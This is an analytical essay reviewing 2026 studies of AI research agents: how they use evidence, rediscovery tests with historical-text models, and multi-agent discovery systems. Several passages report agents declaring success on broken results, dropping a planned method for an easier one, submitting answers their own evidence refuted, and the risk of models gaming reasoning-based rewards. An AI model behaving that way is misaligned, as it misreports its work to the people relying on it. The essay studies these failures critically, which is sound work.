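In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran research agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains, mostly from chemistry and materials science. In four domains, the agent mainly carries out a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation or operating an atomic force microscope. In three, it has to work out something hidden: the structure of a molecule from its spectra, the ions in a solution from chemical tests, or the layout of a circuit from resistance measurements. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, falls in between.

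The team used three base models: GPT-4o (2024), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), and GPT-OSS-120B (2025), an OpenAI model with public weights. Each ran in two simple scaffolds. In one, called ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and its next action as text. In the other, it sends commands through a built-in tool-calling interface.

Agents did far better at following procedures than at identifying unknowns. Using the ReAct framework, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in every run that involved placing a molecule on a catalyst surface. It identified the ions in a solution in 60% of runs when there were three to five candidates, and in 28% when there were 15 or more. GPT-4o identified the ions in 6% and 0% of runs, respectively.

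To study how the agents reached their answers, the researchers used a language model to label the steps in about 626 ReAct traces as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements (interpretations of evidence), updates or commitments (decisions to settle on an answer). The language model also linked steps, for example connecting a piece of evidence to the hypothesis it contradicts.

### A list with the right answer on it

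In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum, which gives clues to how the atoms are arranged.

1. The agent asked a tool for molecules with the formula $\mathrm{C_{18}H_{14}O_2}$ and got back 20 candidates, including the right answer.
2. It wrote that it would work out which candidate matched the NMR data, but instead calculated how many rings and double bonds the formula implies.
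3. It wrote that it would look back at the list and focus on candidates with a methyl ester group, which the right answer has.
4. It then simulated the spectrum of a different molecule, methyl 9-phenanthrenecarboxylate, and went on guessing structures one by one.

That molecule's formula is $\mathrm{C_{16}H_{12}O_2}$, so it can't have been on the list. The agent mentioned its evidence twice and never used it.

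In another run, the same model proposed that a molecule was an isopropyl ester. An isopropyl group should produce a signal from six hydrogens, but the measured signal came from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester". Two messages later, it submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer, saying that simulations are approximate. But the count of six comes from the proposed structure, so no error in the simulation could explain the mismatch.

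### What the percentages mean

Ríos-García and colleagues counted how many traces contained each of several patterns at least once:

| Pattern | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence never used | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| A claim never tested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No belief ever updated | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| A belief revised after refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
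| Several tests converging on one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

They conclude that the agents don't reason scientifically. The traces above support this for particular runs, but the percentages are harder to interpret.

The 68% includes every trace in which the agent left at least one result unused, and the labelling rules treat every tool response as evidence, even a list of files. An agent that used 95% of its results would leave at least one unused in 68% of traces with 22 results, since $1 - 0.95^{22} \approx 0.68$. The rate was highest, at 82%, in the procedural domains, where agents did best, and was 60% in the domains with something hidden.

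The 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which the agent's first idea was right and it had nothing to revise. A more telling measure is how often an agent left a contradiction unresolved, neither revising its hypothesis nor proposing another. This happened in 23% of traces for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24% for GPT-4o and 8% for GPT-OSS-120B.

The labelling may also have made the agents look worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models under test, labelled the traces and was told to omit a link if it was uncertain. Unused evidence and untested claims are both defined by missing links, so each cautious omission could count against an agent. Three experts reviewed the labels on 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of them. They rejected too few to show much about whether they would reject the same ones, and Cohen's kappa between them was only 0.07. One passage in the appendix also gives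 rates of revision after refutation of 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o, which contradict the table of results. The table is consistent with the overall figure of 26%.

The biggest gap is the lack of a human baseline. The researchers write that human practitioners would adapt their reasoning to the task, but didn't label any human's work. Chemists also collect results they never use. If students identified ions with the same simulated tools while thinking aloud, their traces would show whether 26% is low.

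A trace also contains only what the model wrote, which may not be what produced its answer. In Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compares a model's written reasoning to the noises of effort someone might make on the phone to a fitness trainer without doing the exercises. Agents may also use more evidence than their traces show, since a model can use evidence without mentioning it.

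### The model or the scaffold?

The study also estimated how much of an agent's success depends on the model inside it. Each model answered multiple-choice questions about the knowledge and reasoning that each domain requires. From the answers, the researchers estimated an ability $\theta$ for each model in each domain, using a standard formula from educational testing:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

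Here $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers. A second statistical model used these abilities, along with the domain, its difficulty level and the scaffold, to predict success on the research tasks. Estimated reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that this model explained, domain and difficulty level for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. The 41.4% is for reasoning ability alone, although the paper's abstract attributes it to the base model as a whole. Reasoning and knowledge together account for 45.2%.

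The 1.5% may understate how much scaffolds matter, because the statistical model gives each scaffold a single effect across all base models, so opposite effects can cancel. GPT-OSS-120B failed every catalyst-surface run in ReAct and succeeded in every one with tool calling, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in ReAct at identifying molecules. GPT-OSS-120B also produced malformed responses in 41% of its traces, so part of its trouble was probably with the format. Both scaffolds are also basic. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test planners, teams of agents or systems that summarise their own notes, so their claim that better scaffolds alone can't repair the reasoning goes beyond what they measured.

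They did try one strong form of help, which was to start an agent partway through an earlier run. One or two steps from a successful run were enough to improve results in a machine learning task. For molecules, ions and synthesis planning, agents improved only when they received all but the last step or two, by which point little reasoning was left to do. When they instead received nearly all of a failed run, success at identifying molecules and ions fell to 12% or lower. This is better evidence than the labels that agents have trouble abandoning a wrong line of reasoning, because it depends only on whether the final answers were right. (In the ion tasks, the failed run may also have used up some of the sample.)

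Agents rarely succeeded several times in a row, either. For molecules and ions, the measured probability that every attempt succeeded fell below 5% after four to six attempts. A steep fall was likely, because the experiment used tasks that agents solved in 20% to 80% of runs. If each attempt independently has the same probability $p$ of success, the probability that $k$ attempts all succeed is $p^k$, so an agent that succeeds half the time has about a 3% chance of five successes in a row. Still, the result shows that one correct answer from these agents is weak evidence of a reliable method.

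### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated this labelling on models released in 2026. The closest work is *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of 558 traces from 124 tasks in drug discovery, materials science, genomics and literature analysis. Each trace records the agent's reasoning, tool calls, errors, stated confidence and what prompted it to revise. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all succeeded in 84% to 89% of runs, but Claude Opus 4.6 made about 2.5 errors per run, compared with 0.08 for GPT-5.4. Most of Claude's errors involved misusing tools, while most of GPT-5.4's were reasoning errors.

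These success rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because the tasks are different and a language model did the judging. The medium and hard tasks have no reference answers. But Ríos-García and colleagues have published their traces too, so another team could label both collections under the same rules, preferably with a different model.

### Right-looking results with wrong explanations

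*Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) avoids some of these problems by checking an agent's explanation against the agent's own data. Steven Eulig, a physicist at Harvard, gave coding agents a simulator of a light detector buried in glacial ice. He asked whether the arrival times of light could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons.

A muon crosses the ice in a straight line, and the first light from it reaches the detector in a sharp burst. An electron sets off a shower of other particles, whose light arrives more gradually. One quantity that captures the difference is the share of photons (particles of light) that arrive within a short time $W$ of the first one:

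$$f_{\text{early}}(W) = \frac{\text{photons arriving within } W \text{ of the first}}{\text{all photons detected in the event}}$$

With $W$ at one nanosecond and the particle's path 10 metres from the detector, this was about 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. Eulig ran 20 episodes with Claude Opus 4.6, under four sets of instructions:

| Instructions | Chose a timing measure that holds up across distances | Right-looking result, wrong explanation |
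|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| The question and five required steps, including a search for errors | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| The formula above and the physics behind it | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Background information containing a false claim | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The three agents that got the open question wrong made the same mistake. They saw that early light mattered, but measured it as the share of photons arriving in roughly the first quarter of each event's own duration. At 10 metres this share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, so the agents concluded that electrons produce the sharper burst, when muons do. Electron events contain about eight times as many photons, so they are more likely to include a few very late ones that stretch the event. If a late photon stretches an event to 100 nanoseconds, for example, the first quarter lasts 25 nanoseconds and contains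 nearly all the photons. At 25 metres, where both particles produce about four photons, the difference disappeared.

This is like the fitted pendulum curve, which works on Earth and fails on the Moon. To catch such failures, Eulig proposes working out what the agent's explanation predicts at a distance the agent didn't rely on, then running the simulator there. This test exposed four of the seven wrong explanations across all his episodes. He exposed the other three, from the open question, only by recalculating a quantity already known to work, which isn't possible in a real discovery. He designed both checks after classifying the episodes, so their success on all seven doesn't show how well they would do on new explanations.

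All five agents that received the false claim rejected it after seeing the data. This counts against saying that agents in general can't revise a belief, although the claim wasn't their own and the instructions told them to calculate the quantity that would refute it. One of the five then failed to check a claim of its own. It defended its preferred measure by saying that muon light spreads over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, but its own table listed 6.73.

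Four of the five agents given the five required steps stopped using timing and instead used the number of photons or a statistical classifier, without explaining their results. They therefore couldn't be marked as giving a wrong explanation, which may be why the steps appear to have solved the problem. With two Gemini 2.5 models, the same steps produced a wrong explanation in both episodes.

The study covers one simulated detector, and Eulig classified every episode himself. Some classifications are close calls. In the conference abstract of *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, he counts four wrong explanations in the eight Gemini episodes, while in the full paper he counts three and treats the fourth as an ordinary failure. He claims only that the pattern exists, not how common it is. Each agent could run at most six simulations, and it would help to know how many physics students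 would find a sound measure under the same limit.

### Four attempted papers

Real projects last longer than these tasks and give an agent more ways to go wrong. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe four attempts to produce a machine learning paper with little human help. Six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the ideas, plans and evaluation, and Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments. Three of the attempts failed. The researchers list six recurring faults:

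- The agents fell back on what was common in their training data. With instructions to search for the latest version of a software library, one skipped the search and installed an old version.
- They drifted from the plan when it got difficult. One project was meant to combine a world model with a method of planning by tree search, but training ran too slowly, so the agent switched to a simpler standard method and dropped the idea it was supposed to test.
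- They lost track of earlier decisions and invented new settings for experiments whose settings the plan had already fixed.
- They announced success when the results were obviously broken, such as an error of exactly zero.
- They lacked practical knowledge of the field. In one case, the system went on to test its hypothesis although its baseline performed 95% below the published level, which made any comparison meaningless.
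- They designed weak experiments, for example running one with a single random seed, so that chance could explain the result.

The fourth attempt tested whether inconsistent answers from a chatbot could reveal a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safety training. The method didn't work, so the project investigated why. It found that well-trained models refuse such prompts in nearly identical words, and the method counts this consistency as evidence that the prompt is harmless. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted 48 of 254 submissions, including this paper.

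That is a good example of learning from a refuted hypothesis, and the result explains something. But the project was the easiest of the four because it required analysing model responses but no training. People chose the idea and toned down the paper's claims. They also ended most of the failed experiments instead of passing them to the revision agent, so the study can't show how often the system would have recovered on its own. Trehan and Chopra saw these faults in models from 2025 and didn't measure how often each occurred.

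### Making agents record their beliefs

One possible fix is to make the agent write down what it believes and why. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) built a scaffold for this called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent enters each hypothesis in a register with a probability that it is true. It can change the probability only by attaching evidence that it certifies as trustworthy. It can mark a hypothesis as supported when the probability is 0.8 or above and as refuted when it is 0.2 or below. The register keeps every earlier entry.

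They tried it with GPT-5.5 on three questions about crystals. For each question, the agent had to determine which structure is most stable for each compound in a family, according to a computer model of atomic forces, and explain the pattern. In one run, the agent gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50 and lowered it to 0.14 after testing. It then proposed a refined version, gave it a probability of 0.58, and later lowered that to 0.18.

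For comparison, they gave GPT-5.5 the same computational tools with an ordinary planning scaffold, and ran each version three times. The planning agent spent 83% of its research steps on tests and none on belief updates, while the agent with the register moved regularly from tests to evidence to new beliefs. But much of this difference arises because they counted changing a probability in the register as a belief update, and the planning agent had no register. They don't report whether the register led to more accurate conclusions.

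Nor does anything check the probabilities independently. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by how much more likely that evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In one example, the agent lowered a hypothesis from 0.35 to 0.16, which implies a multiplier of

$$\frac{0.16/0.84}{0.35/0.65} \approx 0.35$$

In effect, the agent treated the evidence as about 2.8 times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. It had to give a written reason for the new probability but didn't have to defend the factor of 2.8, and evidence this weak was enough for a verdict of "refuted". Hypotheses that the agent made by merging earlier ones started with an average probability of 0.81, already above the threshold for "supported". No hypothesis that started above 0.7 was overturned. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that either the agent was good at judging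 which ideas deserved confidence, or it didn't test its favourites hard enough.

So far, the protocol has clearly improved bookkeeping, but it is unclear whether it has improved reasoning. Better bookkeeping is still useful because it lets an auditor find where a belief changed and check the evidence. This bookkeeping also seems to need a capable model. GPT-5.5 proposed an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run, while GPT-4.1 proposed only 4.0. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses.

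To test whether the register affects an agent's reasoning, researchers could pause a run, reverse one piece of recorded evidence and let the agent continue. If its later tests and conclusions stayed the same, the register would be only a log. Researchers could also give agents problems whose obvious first answer is wrong, and compare how often the agents find the right answer with and without the register. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) gives the register a more active role by using unresolved conflicts and gaps in the explanation to guide the next hypothesis.

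### Training on the reasoning itself

Ríos-García and colleagues think the lasting fix is to train base models on how they reason as well as on whether they get the right answer. Their test environments already supply tasks, tools and automatic scoring, so developers could add rewards for testing a hypothesis or revising it after a contradiction. If this worked, it would show that the faults come from training rather than from a limit on what language models can do. Revision rates already range from 13% to 41% across the three models, which suggests that the habit can vary a good deal.

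A model might learn to write what the scorer rewards. It could mention every result, report a small change of belief after each test and then give the answer it would have given anyway. The trace would score well but would be slop in Demski's sense, which is work that satisfies the judge without solving the problem.

Rewards that depend on new data would be harder to game. A developer could have the agent state its explanation and use it to predict what will happen under conditions it hasn't tried. The developer would then score the prediction against a new simulator run. Eulig suggests that agents check their own explanations this way before reporting a result, and that researchers test whether training on each step of the reasoning removes the wrong explanations. A model could still pass with a wrong explanation that happened to predict correctly, but the explanation would have to keep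 predicting correctly as the conditions changed.

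## Experiments that withhold a known discovery and ask for it back

An agent can test every hypothesis it proposes and still find nothing worth knowing, so rediscovery tests evaluate what the research produces. Researchers pick a known finding, hide it from a system, give the system roughly what the discoverers had to work with, and measure how much of the finding it recovers.

This kind of test is useful because the answer is already known to be right and worth having. Its main weakness is leakage, which occurs when the system's training data contains the answer. A model trained on a thousand textbooks that cover general relativity can convincingly appear to discover it.

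A success is much weaker evidence that a system can make discoveries of this kind if the answer may have leaked. Suppose a system with this ability would succeed half the time, and any other system would find the answer by chance 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a success then multiplies the odds that the system has the ability by $0.5/0.01$, or 50. If there is also a one-in-four chance that the answer leaked, in which case any system would reproduce it, the factor falls to $0.625/0.2575$, or about 2.4.

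Researchers can keep the answer out of a model's training data by training a new model only on text from before the discovery, or by choosing a discovery too recent for an existing model to have read about. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, uses a cheaper method, rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical terms so that a model can't just match the words. A model might still recognise the disguised problem, so this probably reduces leakage without ruling it out.

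### The 1911 test

The best-known proposal is much more ambitious. On 17 February 2026, Demis Hassabis suggested training an AI system on nothing later than 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He was answering a question at the Indian Institute of Science about what would convince him that a system had reached artificial general intelligence, which he defines as having all the cognitive capabilities that humans have (IISc, *Fireside Chat* transcript, 2026). He thought that the systems of the time would fail. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that also covers other scientific breakthroughs.

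Training text that ran to the end of 1911 could already contain the step that Zahavy considers impossible for a language model, because Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907. In 1911 he used it to predict that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, about half the value he later got from the finished theory. The system would still have to find the equations for curved spacetime, which took Einstein until November 1915 and required help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. But Einstein wrote the 1907 and 1911 papers in German, and the historical models built so far learned mostly or entirely from English, so the test would be harder for them than the date suggests.

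According to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that Einstein was so exceptional that the test really defines superintelligence. Hassabis can reply that his definition covers whatever human brains can do, and Einstein had a human brain. Even so, passing the test would be very strong evidence of understanding, but failing it would be weak evidence against it, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too. We would learn more from a system's failure to make an easier discovery. A good candidate is the conservation of energy, which several people reached more or less independently in the 1840s, so it was evidently within reach of a good scientist at the time.

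Hindsight is a more serious problem, because whoever writes the prompt already knows the discovery. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how many physicists of the time, including Michelson, kept the ether, though the result now seems an obvious reason to drop it. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects shrink in their direction of travel by just enough to hide the effect. A prompt that presents the experiment as a puzzle about whether the ether exists therefore reveals part of what Einstein had to work out.

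Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, identify the ability to pose the right question, or invent the right principle, as the critical skill that AI in physics still lacks. If they are right, a prompt that supplies the question leaves that skill untested. An experimenter could reduce the problem by giving the system a mix of anomalies from the period, including some that led nowhere. In 1903, for instance, the French physicist René Blondlot announced N-rays, which turned out not to exist. A system that built a new physics on N-rays would show poor judgement, which a prompt containing only the anomalies that mattered would not reveal.

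The last, practical objection is that there isn't much old text. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, and nobody will ever find that much text from before 1911. Including text in more languages and improving the scans would help. Developers could also train a historical model on problems that use only the mathematics of the period and have answers a program can check. This might improve the model's reasoning without exposing it to later physics.

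### Three models that learned from old text

Several teams have built such models anyway. The table gives the size of three of them and a rough estimate of the computation used to train each one, assuming six operations per weight for every token processed. The last column gives their accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard grade-school science questions. Most questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

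| Model | Text up to | Weights | Text (tokens) | Training computation | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | about $4 \times 10^{20}$ | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | about $6 \times 10^{21}$ | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | about $2 \times 10^{22}$ | 35.6% |

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made the most direct attempt at rediscovery in a project called Machina Mirabilis. He hoped that GPT-1900, a model trained on text from before 1900, would derive quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. After the initial training, he trained the model on more physics texts, then used reinforcement learning to make it reason about experiments that contradict nineteenth-century physics. The description of one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, lists experiments on the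 photoelectric effect, the glow of hot bodies and radioactive decay. Hla also gave the model the lift thought experiment that led Einstein towards general relativity.

The model mostly failed. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that it produced plausible-sounding physics and usually imitated the phrasing of old texts. Its one striking answer was about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It suggested that light breaks up into a great many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light delivers its energy in packets.

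But Einstein's proposal was useful because it says how much energy each packet carries. An electron escapes with at most

$$K = h\nu - W$$

where $h$ is Planck's constant, $\nu$ is the frequency of the light and $W$ is the energy needed to leave the metal. It follows that brighter light of the same colour frees more electrons but doesn't make them any faster. Separate pulses alone imply nothing of the kind. Newton had also described light as a stream of particles, and nineteenth-century books discuss his theory at length, so the model may have been echoing an old idea. It also takes someone who already knows about photons to pick that sentence out from all the failures.

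The checks against leakage have gaps too. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model includes some data from after 1900, so Hla trained a cleaner one. He also built *GPT-1905*, trained on about 40 billion tokens that should cover Planck's early work but not special relativity. Both are sensible steps, but the lift thought experiment is a bigger problem than a few stray documents, because Einstein arrived at the equivalence principle by imagining almost the same situation.

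Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest of the three models in *Introducing talkie*. They trained it on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931, a cutoff they chose because works of that age are out of copyright in the United States. They built a classifier to filter out later text by detecting anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. The model can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, and an earlier version could list Franklin Roosevelt's legislation.

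Leakage can enter at almost every stage of building such a model. Old scans need transcribing, and conventional software does it so badly that a model learns from the text only 30% as efficiently as it would from a human transcription. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts. They then used Claude models to judge the talkie model's answers and hold practice conversations with it. This training also introduced modern habits, and one early version responded in bulleted lists after it.

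So far, the published tests of the model have required much less than a discovery. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. The surprise rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. They also showed the model a few short programs in Python, a language from 1991, and asked it for new ones. It wrote only one-line programs or made small changes to the examples. In the best case, it was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but they counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts was right, and a model could easily hit upon a one-sign change in that many tries. They mention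 the helicopter, the Turing machine and the photocopier as later inventions that researchers could ask such a model to come up with.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has the cutoff closest to Hassabis's. Nearly 98% of its training text comes from books in Harvard's libraries, and only 0.13% from a collection of Royal Society papers. The team removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes. To avoid leakage in post-training, they accepted an answer as a training example only if its words, apart from a short list like "the" and "this", came from a particular old document.

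Even so, the model contained information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to library catalogues, which may date a journal by the year it began, so a 1960s volume of a journal founded before 1913 had been mistaken for a pre-1913 document.

They also compared leakage across models by asking about 1,744 events from Wikipedia's timelines. The figures below use the looser of their two marking schemes, which doesn't require the right year.

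| Model | Knew events before its cutoff | Knew events after its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 53.3% | 0.9% |

The last column is weak evidence against leakage, because the middle column shows that the model can describe only a fifth of the events it was supposed to learn about. Such a model would rarely reveal events it wasn't supposed to learn about, even if they had leaked into its training data. The questions also cover only public events, while a test that asks a model to rediscover general relativity would need to check for leaked physics. One editor's footnote about Einstein could be enough to compromise that test.

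Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM on historical events and general benchmarks, but didn't ask it for a discovery. They regard it as a step towards models clean enough for Hassabis's test.

### Why a small model's failure says little

GPT-1900 scored no better than guessing on hard grade-school science questions and got only 36.7% right on an easier set. A model this weak is unlikely to rediscover quantum mechanics, even if other language models could.

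Suppose that if large language models can in principle make such discoveries, a model as small as GPT-1900 has perhaps a 1% chance of making one, and that if they can't, its chance is zero. By Bayes' rule, a failure by GPT-1900 then multiplies the odds that large models can make such discoveries by 0.99, which barely changes them. Llama 3.1's largest version, now an old model, took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, nearly 2,000 times as many as talkie and close to 90,000 times as many as GPT-1900.

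Part of the weakness comes from the tests. When Luo and colleagues rewrote some everyday reasoning questions in the style of the 1800s, accuracy rose from 36% to 40% for TypewriterLM and from 32% to 36% for GPT-1900, while two modern models got worse. Levine and colleagues compared their model with a "modern twin", which had the same design and used the same amount of computation but was trained on web text. The twin did better overall, but removing questions that no one in 1930 could have answered roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on language and simple arithmetic.

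The twin would also be a useful control for a rediscovery test. If it couldn't follow a step-by-step derivation of general relativity, we could learn nothing about invention from the historical model's failure to invent the theory. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A failure by that model would be somewhat more informative, although the original ChatGPT was also weak at physics.

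### Three recent papers with their findings withheld

The alternative is to use today's strongest models and look for discoveries they haven't read about. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026) does this with Station, a scaffold in which several agents work as a small research community with no assigned score to improve. The agents run experiments, message each other, and publish papers that other agents can cite.

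Du and Chung took three papers that ICLR had selected for talks in 2025 and 2026. Before running any agents, they split each paper's main findings into 10 to 12 smaller ones. The agents received the paper's research question and the materials to study it, but they were not given the findings and could not access the web. Each run had six agents (three using Gemini 3.1 Pro, two using Claude Opus 4.8 and one using GPT-5.5) and lasted 300 rounds. Another agent then wrote a report of about 8,000 words on the results. A grader using GPT-5.5 gave credit for a finding only if the report stated it and backed it with evidence.

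The system had two mechanisms to stop agents from switching to easier problems. A supervisor agent made each of the others commit to a research direction for at least 60 rounds and refused nearly all requests to change. Every 50 rounds, an agent also paused while GPT-5.5 reviewed its work from an outside expert's point of view.

Station recovered 62.7% of the findings, averaged over three runs of each task. For comparison, Du and Chung gave the same questions and materials to Codex Multiagent-v2, OpenAI's system in which one agent delegates to others, and to version 2 of The AI Scientist with each of the three base models. They let these systems run experiments for at least as long as Station.

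| Subject of the withheld paper | Station, by type of finding | Station overall | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a game-playing network makes plans | Reading plans inside the network 99.1%; how plans form 63.9%; changing plans 60.5% | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Hidden simplicity in a language model's outputs | The simplicity exists 100%; relations carry over 92.6%; putting them to use 18.5% | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
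| How networks remember and forget | Linear networks 60.5%; nonlinear networks 7.4%; trade-offs in memory 53.7% | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

### Descriptions came back more readily than mechanisms

In the first paper, human researchers studied a network that plays a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. They used probing, which means training a simple program to read some quantity from a network's internal activity, and found that the network represents where the boxes will go several moves ahead. They also found that it builds this plan by working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at once, and showed that altering the plan inside the network changes what it does.

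Station's agents almost always recovered the probing results, which show where the network's plans are, but they failed to recover the finding that the network searches from both ends. They therefore did not fully work out how it makes those plans.

In the second paper the pattern is sharper. Write $M(h, f)$ for a language model's output scores when it has read a text $h$ and a continuation $f$. The paper shows that one text's scores are roughly a weighted sum of the scores for other texts:

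$$M(h, f) \approx \sum_j w_j\, M(h_j, f)$$

Because the weights $w_j$ stay the same when the continuation changes, anyone who knows them can predict how the model would continue $h$ by looking only at how it continues the other texts. The agents found nearly every time that the relations carry over to new continuations, but they recovered only 18.5% of the findings about using the relations for prediction (0 to 50% across runs). By de Regt's standard, a scientist who understands a theory can recognise its characteristic consequences, so agents that understood the relations should have recovered more of these findings.

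The third paper is about how recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, store that input and later forget it. Linear networks forget gradually, while nonlinear ones forget abruptly. Station's agents rarely explained the abrupt forgetting, and often spent their time improving the networks' memory scores instead. Du and Chung call this the streetlight effect, after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. An agent gets feedback after every experiment when it is trying to improve a score, but not when it is trying to explain a mechanism.

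More time didn't help much. The average was 61.2% after 100 rounds, and another 200 rounds added 1.5 percentage points. Du and Chung conclude that shorter runs may be enough. The agents may also quickly find what is easy for them and then get stuck, which would be more worrying for a system designed to make agents persist.

The two added mechanisms seem to have helped. When Du and Chung removed both on the planning task, recovery fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, with a pronounced drop in findings about changing the network's plans. But 57.9% is three times the best competitor's score, so about two thirds of Station's lead on that task came from elsewhere. The rest of the lead might come from the mixture of models, the shared papers or something else, and Du and Chung don't claim to know. People also wrote a good deal of research judgement into the review prompts, which warn agents against habits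 such as writing endless diagnostic tools and suggest what to do instead.

The agents showed weaker judgement when they proposed their own research. One of the planning paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that fell outside the paper's findings and gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they focused on details that would reveal little about planning.

### Did the models already know the answers?

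Leakage may explain part of Station's results. The base models' documented cutoffs run from January 2025 to January 2026, and the planning paper came out in April 2025. ICLR posts submissions online during review, months before the conference, so all three papers may have been public before the latest cutoff. Station did best on the oldest paper, as would be expected from leakage, though that task may have been easier.

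Du and Chung reply that the competing systems ran on the same models and recovered little, and that asking the models directly also recovered little. They add that remembering a finding earns no credit without an experiment to support it. The first reply is strong, because if the models could readily recite these papers, The AI Scientist should have done better than 6% to 19% on the planning task. It doesn't fully settle the question, though. A half-remembered idea may surface only in a system that tries many directions, and the agent would then run a real experiment to confirm an idea it had remembered, not originated. Running Station with older models, whose training cutoffs fall well before all three papers, would show how much memory contributes.

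Two further tasks avoid most of the problem because they had no withheld paper. One concerned subliminal learning, in which a "teacher" language model passes a preference, such as liking cats, to a "student" through training data that consists only of numbers. The agents found that the preference passes on best when training can change a part of the student that is neither very small nor very large. Human researchers reported the same pattern in a paper from June 2026, after the models' training cutoffs. The agents also found that when the transfer fails because that part is too large, restricting training to the network's early layers restores it. Du and Chung later checked this with four other animals, and it held for all of them.

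That is good evidence that the agents can find things they haven't read, but weaker evidence that their findings are right. A follow-up by Lawrence Feng in July 2026 showed that the pattern disappears with enough data and a learning rate tuned for each size, so the agents and the human researchers seem to have found the same thing partly because they made the same choices. In the other task, on mistakes by models that describe images, the agents' proposed fix raised the number of correct answers from 28 to 35 out of 40. On 1,000 new examples, it raised the same model's accuracy from 88.4% to 89.2%, and other models gained between 1.2 and 12.7 percentage points. People had also picked out promising results from the agents' work before testing them.

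### How much the question gave away

Du and Chung supplied the question in every task, and the wording of a question can contain much of the answer. The agents studying language models had to find out whether the outputs "exhibit low-rank structure", which is the mathematical name for the simplicity that the original researchers discovered. Every system recovered at least 86% of the findings that such structure exists, but the original researchers had to think of looking for it themselves. Likewise, someone told to study how a network balances two demands on its memory already knows that there is a trade-off.

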